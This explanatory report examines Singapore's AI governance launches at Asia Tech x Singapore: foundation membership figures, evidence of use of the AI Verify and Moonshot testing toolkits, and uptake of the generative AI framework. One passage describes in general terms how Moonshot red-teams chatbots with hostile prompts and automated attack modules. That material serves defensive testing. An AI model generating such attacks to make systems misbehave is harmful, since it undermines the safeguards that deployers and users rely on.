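# What Followed the AI Governance Announcements at Asia Tech x Singapore: Adoption, Uptake and Outcomes

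## What was announced, and who joined the AI Verify Foundation

Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) is an annual technology event in Singapore. It is organised by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes and regulates the country's digital sector, and the events company Informa Tech. The event consists of ATxSummit, an invitation-only policy meeting for government and industry, and a trade fair with industry conferences. Singapore's ministers use it to announce tools, guidance and programmes for AI governance, meaning the testing, documentation and oversight intended to keep AI systems safe and fair.

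AI Verify is a testing framework with 11 principles and accompanying software. It was first built for conventional models that classify or predict. Project Moonshot is a toolkit for testing large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI is a guidance document. The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit company that IMDA wholly owns, brings businesses together to work on AI testing and runs many of the programmes.

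Companies are free to ignore these announcements. When IMDA launched the foundation in June 2023, it wrote that Singapore did not currently intend to introduce general AI regulation, according to Microsoft's copy of *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI*. The effect of the announcements therefore depends on what companies chose to do in response.

### The launches, 2022 to 2026

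Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced AI Verify, the oldest of these products, at the World Economic Forum in Davos rather than at ATxSG, according to her ministry's release, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). The release is dated 26 May; *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, dates the announcement itself to 25 May.

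Several later launches also started elsewhere and reached ATxSG afterwards. IMDA and the foundation announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies with specialist testing firms, at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. They brought the findings to ATxSummit that May, as the AI Verify Foundation's *News* page records. Teo announced the scheme to accredit testing firms on 18 May 2026 at the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a separate meeting, as Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) reported in *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). ATxSummit took place the same week, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) covers both events.

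The framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) came out at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An updated version with case studies was out by May, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore expands AI deployment efforts with OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and industry partners* (2026). PR Newswire's recap of ATxSG 2025 mentions a starter kit for testing LLM applications, but *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) dates that kit's release to January 2026. Chee's article is about a second kit, for testing agents, which IMDA launched in October 2026 at an industry event unconnected with ATxSG.

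| Date | Launch | First announced at ATxSG? | Promise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AI Verify, pilot version | No: World Economic Forum, Davos | Early access for self-testing; reports to show stakeholders; industry benchmarks later | Ministry of Communications and Information |
| June 2023 | AI Verify Foundation; open-source release of AI Verify | Yes | A neutral platform, a community of contributors, broad adoption of AI testing | Microsoft |
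| Late 2023 | Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox | No | New testing capabilities and tools for generative AI | AI Verify Foundation |
| May 2024 | Generative AI framework | Yes | Guidance in nine dimensions; implementation guidelines to follow | AI Verify Foundation |
| May 2024 | Project Moonshot, beta version | Yes | An open-source way to evaluate LLM applications before and after release | AI Verify Foundation |
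| February 2025 | Global AI Assurance Pilot | No: Paris summit; findings at ATxSummit 2025 | Norms and good practice for testing generative AI applications | AI Verify Foundation |
| May 2025 | AI Verify framework extended to generative AI, with a crosswalk (a table matching it to US guidance) | Yes | Easier compliance for firms working in both countries | AI Verify Foundation |
| May 2025 | Starter kit for testing LLM applications | Yes; release in January 2026 | Practical help for companies testing AI in their own business | PR Newswire; Chee |
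| Mid-2025 | Global AI Assurance Sandbox | No | A continuing version of the pilot, matching companies with testers | AI Verify Foundation |
| January 2026 | Agentic AI framework | No: World Economic Forum; update in May 2026 | A structured way to deploy agents responsibly | Tech Edition; Chee |
| May 2026 | AI Tester Accreditation Programme | No: scientific meeting in ATxSummit week | Recognition for competent testing firms | AI Verify Foundation |
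| October 2026 | Starter kit for testing AI agents | No: AI Assurance Exchange | A method for checking what an agent did as well as its result | Chee |

Only five of the twelve began at ATxSG, and few of the promises came with a date. In May 2024, the foundation agreed to build testing tools that would inform version 1.0 of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Business Wire reported that the benchmark was due that autumn. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* gives the third quarter of 2026 as the expected opening. A cybersecurity taskforce that IMDA unveiled alongside the agent kit is due to publish guidelines in the first half of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Neither the 2022 release nor the 2023 one sets a target for how many companies should be using AI Verify by a given year, so it is easier to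 check whether Singapore delivered a tool than whether the tool did as well as its makers hoped.

### Four levels of evidence

Singapore could deliver everything in that table on time without changing how anyone builds or uses AI. Evidence of uptake falls into four levels, and a figure from one of them says little about the next:

1. An organisation signs up. It joins the foundation, enters a programme or expresses interest.
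2. It obtains a tool, usually by downloading it.
3. It is on record as a user, with a named system and a published account of what it tested.
4. Something changes as a result: it fixes a fault, postpones a release or drops a product.

Official wording tends not to distinguish clearly between these levels. In 2022 the ministry listed ten companies, including DBS Bank, Google and Singapore Airlines, that had "already tested and/or provided feedback" on AI Verify. The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether any particular company had run a test. A year later IMDA wrote that the pilot had "attracted the interest" of over 50 companies, which barely meets the first level. The AI Verify Foundation seeks more detail on its form for collecting user stories, where it asks companies which model they tested, which version of AI Verify they used, and what they did afterwards. A company that answered all of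 these questions publicly would provide evidence at the third level and possibly the fourth.

Membership of the foundation is first-level evidence, and it is the figure that officials have quoted most consistently since 2023.

### What members sign up to

The foundation has two classes of member, premier and general. Under the terms IMDA announced at the launch, premier members set AI Verify's strategic direction and development roadmap. The seven premier members at launch were Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce, Aicadium (an AI company set up by the state investor Temasek) and IMDA. The announcement gave general members no comparable role.

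According to the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, a separate contract with the foundation sets out each member's detailed rights and duties. Neither class of member belongs to the foundation in the company-law sense, so premier members have a say in its direction but no share in its ownership. An earlier copy of the charter gave premier members one formal power, requiring two-thirds of their representatives to approve any amendment to the charter. IMDA still has a strong influence over the foundation. Ong Chen Hui, who chaired the governing committee in 2024, was also an assistant chief executive of IMDA.

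Joining does not appear to require any testing. Neither the launch announcement nor the AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* makes a test a condition of membership. The membership also suggests this, since it includes the Asia Internet Coalition, an association that joined on behalf of its member companies' interests and has no obvious AI product to test with a toolkit.

Premier members have sometimes promised more. According to the AI Verify Foundation's account of its first anniversary, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Dell became premier members at ATxSG 2024, where AWS's Elsie Tan said the company would contribute testing algorithms to the toolkit. By 2026, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Foundation had nine premier members: six of the original seven, plus AWS, Dell and Resaro.

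Aicadium dropped out of the premier class. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, from the 2023 launch, it was "proud to be a premier member". By March 2025 nearly the same text appeared among the general members' statements, without the word "premier". Resaro's arrival as a premier member matters more, because Resaro sells AI testing. Chee reported that it was one of the first five firms the foundation accredited in October 2026, so the foundation has accredited one of its own premier members. A buyer relying on the accreditation would want to know this, though it is not evidence of favouritism.

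### Did membership triple in a year?

The foundation's membership at launch is uncertain. Microsoft's copy of the launch release gives "more than 50" general members. PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023), published on 7 June, gives "more than 60", a figure TechNode Global repeated. IMDA's 2023/2024 annual report, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*, later put the total at launch at 60 corporate members. Since seven of these were premier members, that total is consistent with "more than 50" general members but not with "more than 60".

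Later membership counts come from the foundation and IMDA, except for one in *Singapore*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie on the evaluation sandbox. In the 2024/2025 edition of *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*, IMDA wrote that membership had tripled "in the last year" to 200 companies.

| When | Members | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 60 in all | IMDA, looking back |
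| Late 2023 | Over 60, general members only | Baker McKenzie |
| Late May 2024 | Over 120 | AI Verify Foundation |
| 2024, after May | Over 140 | IMDA |
| 2025, after May | 200 | IMDA |

IMDA's claim that membership tripled to 200 in a year conflicts with its own previous report, which gave 140 members. Growth from 140 to 200 is about 43%, and growth from the 120 members of May 2024 is about 67%. To triple to 200, membership must have started near 67, roughly where it stood in 2023. Measuring by financial year hardly helps, because membership would have had to be near 67 in April 2024 and then almost double before the end of May. The most likely explanation is that IMDA measured from the launch and described two years of fast growth as one year's.

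The latest official total is also 200 members. In 2026, IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* still showed the 2023 figures of seven premier and "more than 60" general members.

Membership appears to have grown since, judging by a partial count. The AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* gives short statements from many general members in rough alphabetical order. The March 2025 version had 37 statements between the start of the list and the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group. The July 2026 version had 51, including all 37 earlier ones. If the whole membership had grown at that rate from 200, it would have reached around 275 by July 2026. That is probably too high, because new companies often have names starting with "AI", which puts them in this part of the alphabet. In November 2026 the foundation listed Kimi, the software company SmartOSC and the casino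 operator Resorts World Sentosa among its new members.

### Who joins, and why

Those 51 statements can be sorted by what each member describes as its business, though some cases are borderline.

| Kind of member | Statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Builds AI or uses it in its own products and services | 19 | Adobe, AIA, Alibaba Cloud, Bosch |
| Sells AI testing, governance, security or risk services | 18 | Advai, Armilla, BABL AI, Bureau Veritas |
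| Consultancy or advisory firm | 6 | Accenture, BCG X, BDO |
| Trade or professional body | 4 | ACCA, Asia Internet Coalition, BSA |
| Public research agency | 1 | A*STAR |
| Unclear from the statement | 3 | |

So more than a third of this group have something to sell to companies worried about their AI. Their share has grown, from 8 of the 37 statements from March 2025 to 10 of the 14 that appeared over the next sixteen months. Alphabetical order also exaggerates this, because it puts names like AgenticAssure.ai, AssureQA and Audit Adventures near the top, so the proportions should not be applied to the full membership. A rising count need not mean that more companies are having their AI tested, because some of the rise comes from companies hoping to do the testing. Singapore wants more of these companies, and the accreditation scheme exists partly to increase their number.

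Members mostly give broad reasons for joining, such as shared values, trust and a wish to help write standards. A few are more candid. BGA, an advisory firm that works between companies and regulators, described the foundation as a chance for companies to shape how AI technologies, testing and regulation develop together. Bosch wrote of exchanging practices and keeping up with developments. These are sensible reasons to join, but none of them requires a company to use the toolkit.

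None of the 51 statements reports a completed test with AI Verify or Moonshot. Beamery, which makes recruitment software, mentions a third-party audit of its algorithms, but not one using either tool. Most members presumably write their statements on joining, so the statements are weak evidence of what members did later. The foundation also does not seem to update them. In both March 2025 and July 2026, the statement from Amdocs, which supplies software to banks and other customers, read that it "will be embedding AI Verify toolkit into our service offerings".

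The membership total also doesn't measure adoption among companies that use AI. The 200 members include foreign firms, vendors and associations. According to IMDA's figures in the 2024/2025 report, 14.5% of Singapore's small and medium-sized enterprises and 62.5% of its larger ones were using AI in 2024, so the companies with AI systems to test far outnumber the members.

For some members, joining led to testing. Changi General Hospital was the first public healthcare institution to join, and it then had a generative AI tool for summarising colonoscopy and tissue reports tested under the assurance pilot. The membership list would not have shown that this test took place, but IMDA's published account of it names the hospital, the tester and the tool.

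## Company use of AI Verify and Moonshot

Changi General Hospital had an outside firm's help with its test. AI Verify and Moonshot let companies do the testing themselves.

### How AI Verify works

A company starts by picking one model, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. It also chooses a report template, which determines the checks and tests it must complete. Developers and compliance staff can then work on their parts separately.

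Compliance staff answer the process checks, which are questions about how the company built the model and supervises its use. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, part of the documentation for the current version of the toolkit, lists 85 criteria in 11 checklists. The checklists follow the framework's principles, which IMDA sets out as transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and a combined principle on inclusive growth and the well-being of society and the environment.

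To run the technical tests, developers upload the trained model as a file, add test data with the correct answers and set the parameters, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide*. The software treats the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and examining the outputs. Fairness tests compare the model's results for different groups of people, such as men and women applying for the same loan. Explainability tests estimate how much each input, such as income or age, contributes to a decision. Robustness tests alter the inputs slightly and check whether the model still gets the answer right.

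These tests cover only three of the 11 principles. For the other eight, a reader of the report depends on the company's own answers and any supporting documents it can produce.

The software then combines the answers and test results into a report, which the company can share or keep private. The whole process runs on the company's own computers, so it does not have to give its model or its customers' data to anyone else. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), written for a fictional "ABC Company" with a credit-risk model, is 71 pages long.

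The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that AI Verify has "no pass or fail". IMDA says the toolkit does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias. A company could therefore get a poor fairness result, change nothing, and still truthfully say it had used AI Verify.

The original toolkit also cannot test generative AI. It works on models that use tabular data or images to assign categories or predict numbers. Version 2.0's technical tests are also limited to tabular data and images, although IMDA extended the written framework to generative AI in 2025.

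### Who has used AI Verify?

More than 50 companies took an interest in the 2022 pilot, and IMDA names Dell, Hitachi and IBM among them. Published accounts later described Dell and IBM using AI Verify. Hitachi was not on the foundation's list of users in 2025, so it is unclear whether its interest led to a test.

The ten companies that the ministry named in 2022 were more closely involved with AI Verify, though sources describe their role differently. IMDA now writes that it developed the tool "in consultation with" them. *U4SSC Case study Singapore*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, goes further than the ministry did and lists seven of the ten as having "already participated in this test".

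In one of the company statements that IMDA published at the 2022 launch of AI Verify, a firm described testing the alpha version that April on a transport project. The firm was probably NCS, a technology company that the ministry listed with the Land Transport Authority. Standard Chartered was vaguer, writing that it was "delighted to have supported" the framework. Singapore Airlines and the recruitment software company X0PA later described their tests in some detail. If the transport firm was NCS, at least three of the ten listed companies tested AI Verify.

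The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users*, a page of case studies, provides better evidence. In 2025 it had seven entries, five of which described a company using AI Verify. The other two were about the testing firm Resaro. One covered its contributions to open-source software, and the other covered its test of a generative AI search assistant at Singapore Airlines.

| Company | System tested | Version or date | What the company reported |
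|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Airlines | Joey, a chatbot that answers staff questions about HR | Beta | Technical tests did not support the model; process checks led to changes in how it develops AI |
| X0PA | Model that predicts which job applicants will make a shortlist | Alpha, 2022; use continued | Fairness checks helped it choose the model's inputs |
| IBM | Credit-risk model | First working version, in the pilot | Technical tests would benefit from more international work |
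| STRIDES Digital | Model that predicts how busy electric-vehicle chargers are | First working version, June 2023 | Clearer view of the system's objectives and risks |
| Dell | Not named in the summary | Not given in the summary | "Fairer and more explainable solutions" |

Singapore Airlines is the most informative case, mainly because it ran into so many problems. Its Joey system, launched in April 2021, finds and ranks HR documents in response to a question. The AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success* explains that the toolkit did not support this kind of language model, so the airline used the process checks and the written framework where it could. The airline also spent substantial time learning how AI Verify organised its principles, setting up a suitable computing environment and documenting the results.

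The airline later built tests of the relevant principles into different stages of its development process and improved its model card, a short document describing what a model does and how well. It also added a visual aid showing how well people could explain a model's behaviour. These changes could affect every later system the airline builds, which is arguably worth more than a single bug fix. But the account describes no fault that testing found in Joey, and the changes came mostly from a checklist and a good deal of staff time, with little contribution from the software's technical tests.

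X0PA had an easier time. The toolkit could test its type of model, and the company needed about two weeks to understand what AI Verify required and produced. It then built a pipeline to convert its data into the right format, so that it could check for bias whenever it wanted. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring*, the fairness measures showed where bias might arise and helped the company choose which facts about a candidate the model should use. The account does not make clear whether the tests found any actual bias, and it gives no fairness scores, so readers cannot tell whether the model became fairer.

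In its marketing, X0PA AI describes itself as the first HR technology platform to achieve "AI VERIFY certification". It is unclear what this means, since a company runs AI Verify on its own model and gets a report with no pass mark. An employer choosing recruitment software might reasonably take "certification" to mean that someone independent had examined and approved the product.

IBM was the most openly critical. It joined the international pilot with a credit-risk model, and said in the AI Verify Foundation's *IBM’s Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify* that the robustness, explainability and fairness tests could all benefit from international help because the science was young. IBM still called AI Verify a good start and planned to support the framework in its own AI governance product. STRIDES Digital, part of the Singapore transport company SMRT, gave more general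 praise, telling the AI Verify Foundation that the framework helped it handle data responsibly and build trust.

Singapore Airlines, X0PA, IBM and STRIDES Digital all describe early versions of the toolkit, and only X0PA states outright that it continued to use it. These accounts probably lean positive. The foundation collects them through a form that asks companies whether they would recommend AI Verify, and a company that gave up on the toolkit halfway through has little reason to fill in the form.

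But five is a minimum, because anyone can run the open-source toolkit without telling the foundation, and a bank that found bias in its lending model would have good reasons not to publish that. The true number of users is probably higher, perhaps several times higher, but the published record can't support a firmer estimate.

### How Moonshot works

Moonshot deals with a different problem, how to test chatbots. A model that approves loans gives one of a few possible answers, which software can compare with the right one. A chatbot can write almost anything, so a tester has to choose what to ask it and how to judge the replies.

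The tester first connects Moonshot to the system being tested. For models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, this takes little more than an API key, the password that lets one program use another. A company testing its own application has to write a short piece of code called a connector.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot*, the description that accompanies the software package, compares benchmarks to exam questions. Each test, called a "recipe", consists of a set of prompts, usually with target answers, and a metric for scoring the replies. Recipes on a common theme make up a "cookbook". The software includes well-known general benchmarks and narrower ones, such as tests of Tamil or medical knowledge, and companies can write their own.

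One Moonshot recipe tests for toxic language by giving the system a toxic phrase to complete and scoring the output with a separate classifier. A toxicity score from 0 to 19 gets an A, 20 to 39 a B, and so on down to an E for 80 or more. A system can therefore produce some toxic text and still get an A. Grades are hard to compare across recipes because the grading scales differ and some recipes have none.

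Moonshot also supports red-teaming, in which testers write hostile prompts to try to make a system do something its makers did not intend. A tester can send the same prompt to several systems at once and compare the replies. Because people can write only a limited number of attacks by hand, Moonshot includes attack modules that generate hostile prompts automatically.

After testing, the tester gets a report with charts, plus a file containing every prompt and reply from the benchmark tests. The file is arguably more useful than the letter grades, because a hospital or bank can read the worst answers and decide whether they matter for its own patients or customers.

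### What do 30,000 downloads mean?

In its 2024/2025 annual report, IMDA wrote that Moonshot had "gained strong industry traction" and that users had downloaded it more than 30,000 times. It did not explain what it had counted or over what period.

There are several reasons to think that far fewer than 30,000 people or companies use it:

- A full installation has three parts: the main program, the test data and the web interface. If IMDA counted each part, one installation would count as three downloads.
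- Moonshot has had 25 versions. Someone who installed each new one would account for 25 downloads.
- Many companies use automated systems that rebuild and retest their software whenever a developer changes it. The foundation offers an edition for this purpose, described in the AI Verify Foundation's *moonshot cicd*. If such a system fetches a fresh copy of Moonshot on each run, one company could generate hundreds of downloads in a month.

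Package download counts can also miss users. A whole team may share one copy on a server, and developers can copy the source code directly or start their own modified version, known as a fork, without downloading the package.

The undercount seems to be a smaller problem than the gap between total downloads and current use. depscope's *aiverify-moonshot*, an undated entry on a site that tracks software packages, shows 26 downloads a week for version 0.7.6, which was current in February 2026. If Moonshot reached 30,000 downloads in roughly its first year, it averaged over 500 a week. Interest may have fallen sharply after the launch, IMDA may have counted much more than the one package that depscope tracks, or both. In any of these cases, the 30,000 is not a count of current users, and regular users could number in the tens or the thousands.

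Moonshot has an impressive download figure, but none of the seven summaries on the foundation's 2025 list of users mentions it. The list therefore gives no example of a named company using Moonshot on a named system with a published result, whereas AI Verify has at least a little evidence of this kind.

DataRobot (2024), which sells a platform for building AI, announced during the week of Moonshot's launch that it had integrated evaluation measures "aligned with" the project. That would have made similar tests available to DataRobot's customers, but the announcement does not show whether any customer ran them.

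In the same annual report, IMDA made the more substantial claim that Microsoft had adopted Moonshot's red-teaming modules and integrated them into PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for finding risks in generative AI. Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT in February 2024, three months before Moonshot's launch, so its announcement does not show whether Microsoft added the modules later. The claim is plausible, because Moonshot's open-source licence allows this kind of reuse and Microsoft is a premier member of the foundation. But it relies on IMDA's statement alone, which does not specify which modules Microsoft adopted.

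If Microsoft did adopt Moonshot's attacks, PyRIT may be one of Moonshot's more important routes to users. Security teams could be running attacks written in Singapore without installing Moonshot, and its download count would not include those teams. Part of Moonshot's value would then lie in its library of attacks, whatever happens to the program.

### Are the tools still maintained?

In November 2026, the AI Verify Foundation still offered the AI Verify and Moonshot toolkits on its website and advertised Moonshot's integration with the starter kit for testing LLM applications. Companies could therefore still get the tools, but this does not show whether anyone was still improving them.

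The evidence for Moonshot is firmer up to early 2026. A record of its code repository, the AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023), shows a change to the code on 3 February 2026. By then 35 people had made 1,159 changes, other developers had created 59 forks, and 308 had starred the project, roughly the equivalent of bookmarking it. It had only two open issues (unanswered bug reports or requests), which could mean that problems were handled promptly or that few people used the software heavily enough to find any.

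Moonshot was also still officially in beta some 20 months after its launch. This matters more for Moonshot than it would for AI Verify because companies train new models to resist known attacks. A set of hostile prompts therefore becomes less informative with age, and a system that resists all of them may still be vulnerable to newer ones.

depscope gives the package an overall health score of 59 out of 100 and advises caution. The breakdown is less alarming than the total: 20 out of 25 for maintenance and full marks for security, but 0 out of 20 for popularity and 2 out of 15 for community. These scores measure the condition of a software package. They don't tell a company whether Moonshot's tests would catch the faults that matter in its chatbot.

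### Criticism and IMDA's response

The most specific criticism of AI Verify came from its early users. Singapore Airlines found that it supported too few kinds of model, and IBM thought the technical tests needed work. IMDA largely agrees. It says it set up the foundation because AI testing is a young field, and it hopes the foundation will bring in outside expertise. For generative AI, IMDA has responded with Moonshot. Companies can use results from Moonshot's edition for automated systems in an AI Verify report, which partly makes up for the older toolkit's inability to test chatbots.

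It is less clear whether the tools reach the companies that need them most. IMDA's director of tech policy, Arisa Siong, argued in a profile of the agency in Technology Magazine (2026) that large enterprises can afford their own governance boards, while smaller companies rely heavily on generic assurances from vendors. The magazine presented Moonshot as a way to close that gap. Moonshot is free, but a company still has to install it, write a connector, choose suitable tests and interpret the replies, and a small company without specialist staff may struggle with all four. Even Singapore Airlines, which has far more resources, found AI Verify's process checks demanding.

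The published usage figures do not establish how widely companies use AI Verify and Moonshot, since they come from IMDA, which built AI Verify and owns the foundation behind Moonshot. A better figure would probably give users as a share of potential users. The same profile does this for another IMDA product, reporting that 70% of lawyers doing legal research in Singapore had adopted GPT-Legal, which IMDA developed with the Singapore Academy of Law. The equivalent for Moonshot would be the share of Singapore companies with LLM applications that had used it to test at least one of them.

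## Uptake of the generative AI framework

The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI is a 35-page document that companies can follow or ignore without anyone else knowing, whereas they have to download Moonshot before they can use it. Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, launched the framework at ATxSG on 30 May 2024, according to The Nation Thailand's *S'pore launches new governance framework for generative AI*. The framework builds on an earlier one for conventional AI, which Singapore published in 2019 and revised in 2020.

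### The nine dimensions

The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) covers nine areas, which it calls dimensions. "Deployers" here includes companies that build AI applications and those that offer them to users.

| Dimension | Main recommendations | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Divide responsibility according to each party's control over the system; consider indemnities and insurance for what remains | Model developers, cloud providers, deployers, lawmakers |
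| Data | Clarify how privacy law applies to AI training; discuss copyright with all sides; check data quality | Policymakers, AI developers |
| Trusted development and deployment | Adopt common safety practices, disclose them on a "food label", and evaluate models in a standard way | Model developers, deployers |
| Incident reporting | Give outsiders a way to report flaws; decide which incidents need a formal report | AI developers, deployers, governments |
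| Testing and assurance | Use outside testers, standardise their methods and eventually accredit them | Companies, standards bodies, governments |
| Security | Design security in from the start; develop new tools, such as filters for unsafe prompts | AI developers |
| Content provenance | Label AI-generated content with watermarks or secure records of its origin | Publishers, content creators, policymakers |
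| Safety and alignment research | Invest in keeping models in line with human intentions, and cooperate across borders | Governments, research institutes, AI companies |
| AI for public good | Widen access, improve public services, retrain workers and limit energy use | Governments, industry, educational institutions |

All of this is voluntary. The AI Verify Foundation describes the contents as practical suggestions and a first step towards more detailed guidelines.

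Adoption of the framework is therefore hard to define. A bank could publish a disclosure for its chatbot, similar to a food label, but it could not clarify privacy law or found a national research institute. Even a bank that did everything it could would act on only six or seven of the framework's nine dimensions.

### Why uptake is hard to measure

Companies that follow the framework don't register, report to IMDA or receive a certificate, so there is no official record of who they are.

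It would also be hard to credit the framework when companies follow its recommendations, because many of them were already common practice by May 2024. Developers were already using human feedback to make their models safer and running benchmarks and red-teaming exercises. Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had begun to cover some customers' legal risks, such as copyright claims.

IMDA published better evidence of uptake for the earlier framework. IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore* describes a self-assessment guide and two volumes of case studies. The first volume covers eight organisations, including DBS Bank, HSBC and Visa. The second covers four more, including Google and the Australian city of Darwin, and has a section on projects with another four companies. However, IMDA writes that the organisations "implemented or aligned" their practices with the framework,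 so a company whose practices already matched it would qualify without changing anything.

IMDA's overview, last updated in July 2025, has no comparable list for the generative AI framework and no count of companies that have adopted it. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from official documents that take up similar ideas and from companies' stated plans.

### From a recommendation to a check

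The most detailed of these documents is the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, which IMDA extended to generative AI in May 2025. It lists 106 checks, compared with 85 criteria in version 2.0 of the toolkit. Seventeen of the checks cover safety and 15 cover transparency, but only one covers explainability. This fairly reflects the science, since IMDA and the foundation acknowledged in 2024 that large models are hard to interpret.

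The food label shows how a broad recommendation can turn into something a company can check:

1. In 2024, IMDA and the foundation suggested seven things to disclose about a model, including its training data, evaluation results, known risks and intended use.
2. Check 1.7.2 of the *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* is more specific. It tells companies to publish a model card, or a similar card for the whole AI system, where this would serve the public interest or help build trust.
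3. As evidence, the company could point to a card on its website that sets out the system's purpose, testing, limitations and safeguards.
4. The company then answers "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and explains its answer if necessary.

A related check, 1.1.6, covers what companies tell users and authorities. Evidence can include red-teaming results and the origin of the training data.

Anyone can verify that a card exists, which is an improvement on a general call for transparency. But a company can decide that publication is unnecessary and answer "N/A", and a company that answers "Yes" may still have published an inaccurate or incomplete card. An external auditor could check the card, and auditors are among the framework's intended users, but companies don't have to hire one.

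These checks resemble the food label, but one did not necessarily lead to the other. IMDA organised the checks under AI Verify's 11 principles rather than the 2024 framework's nine dimensions, and the AI Verify Foundation does not mention that framework in its summary of the extension.

### Crosswalks to other frameworks

IMDA has also matched the AI Verify checks to foreign and international guidance. The first of these crosswalks, in 2023, was to the general AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework and The U.S. NIST AI Risk Management Framework* describes this crosswalk.

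The May 2025 crosswalk covers NIST's generative AI profile and matches the profile's action GV-1.2-001 with several AI Verify checks, including 1.1.6 (NIST, 2025). A company that has documented its system for one framework can therefore reuse some of that work for the other.

The AI Verify Foundation reports similar mappings to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and to the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries drew up for developers of advanced AI. The testing framework's introduction also describes the framework as consistent with guidance from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). This is a looser claim than a mapping of individual checks.

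The crosswalks help companies that operate in several countries, but they are weak evidence of uptake. They map AI Verify rather than the 2024 framework, and they show only that different institutions recommend similar things. The framework's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* makes it easier to find but does not show that anyone uses it.

### Is the chatbot info card the promised food label?

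In July 2026, Teo launched IMDA's voluntary *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, which encourage deployers to publish a "chatbot info card" for users. The guidelines apply to chatbots that customers or the public use, but not to internal ones for staff.

IMDA encourages a card that covers at least what the chatbot can do, how safe and reliable it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. Each area needs at least one concrete statement, so "we take safety seriously" would not be enough. Users should see a short safety statement and a link to the card when they first open the chatbot, and should be able to find the card easily afterwards.

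The card covers about half of what IMDA and the foundation proposed for the food label:

| Proposed for the food label in 2024 | On the chatbot info card? |
|---|---|
| Training data | Not among the suggested disclosures, apart from whether users' own data trains models |
| Training infrastructure and environmental impact | Not among the suggested disclosures |
| Evaluation results | Optional; a description of testing is enough, without scores |
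| Safety measures | Yes |
| Risks and limitations | Yes |
| Intended use | Yes |
| Protection of users' data | Yes |

Most of the gaps have sensible explanations. The food label was mainly for models, and its readers would include companies building on those models. The info card is for members of the public, who are unlikely to care which chips trained a model. Many deployers also buy their models from someone else, and IMDA does not expect them to vouch for details they cannot verify.

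The card resembles the food label, but it puts only part of the 2024 proposal into practice, and only for one kind of application. IMDA compares it to a medical label and justifies it by citing interviews with chatbot users and the lack of clear information for consumers. The card leaves out technical information that companies building on models still need.

Google, Meta, DBS, OCBC, Singapore Airlines and Synapxe, which runs technology for public healthcare, intend to use the guidelines as a reference over the following 12 months, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026). The National Library Board and the Health Promotion Board have similar plans for their chatbots.

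Using something "as a reference" is a modest commitment, and a company could meet it without publishing a card. IMDA thanks all six named organisations for helping with the guidelines, so their support is weak evidence about companies that had no part in the drafting. OpenAI also helped, and IMDA uses ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot the guidelines cover, but Xinhua did not name OpenAI, though its list may be incomplete.

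### What the government did itself

Singapore's government has acted on several recommendations only a government could carry out. In 2024, IMDA and the foundation wanted policymakers to explain how privacy law applies to generative AI. The Personal Data Protection Commission issued guidelines on this in July 2026 after consulting 40 organisations, as GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?* reported.

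GovInsider describes these guidelines as advisory, whereas Chng (2026), in *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules*, wrote that organisations "must notify" consumers when they use personal data to train or improve generative AI. Both could be right, since advisory guidelines can explain duties that companies already have under privacy law.

The accreditation scheme for testing firms also matches a suggestion in the 2024 framework. The evidence of uptake is weaker for AI for public good. By July 2025, IMDA had supported over 200 small and medium-sized companies through two generative AI sandboxes. But these helped companies try AI tools, and the framework had cited one such sandbox as an existing example.

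### Contributing to guidance and following it

The framework's acknowledgements list 37 names under "industry", including Google, Mastercard, OpenAI and Singapore Airlines. They gave feedback on the framework, but that doesn't mean they agreed with it or changed anything afterwards. The trade bodies on a separate list include the Motion Picture Association and the Recording Industry Association Singapore, which had an obvious interest in the framework's position on copyright.

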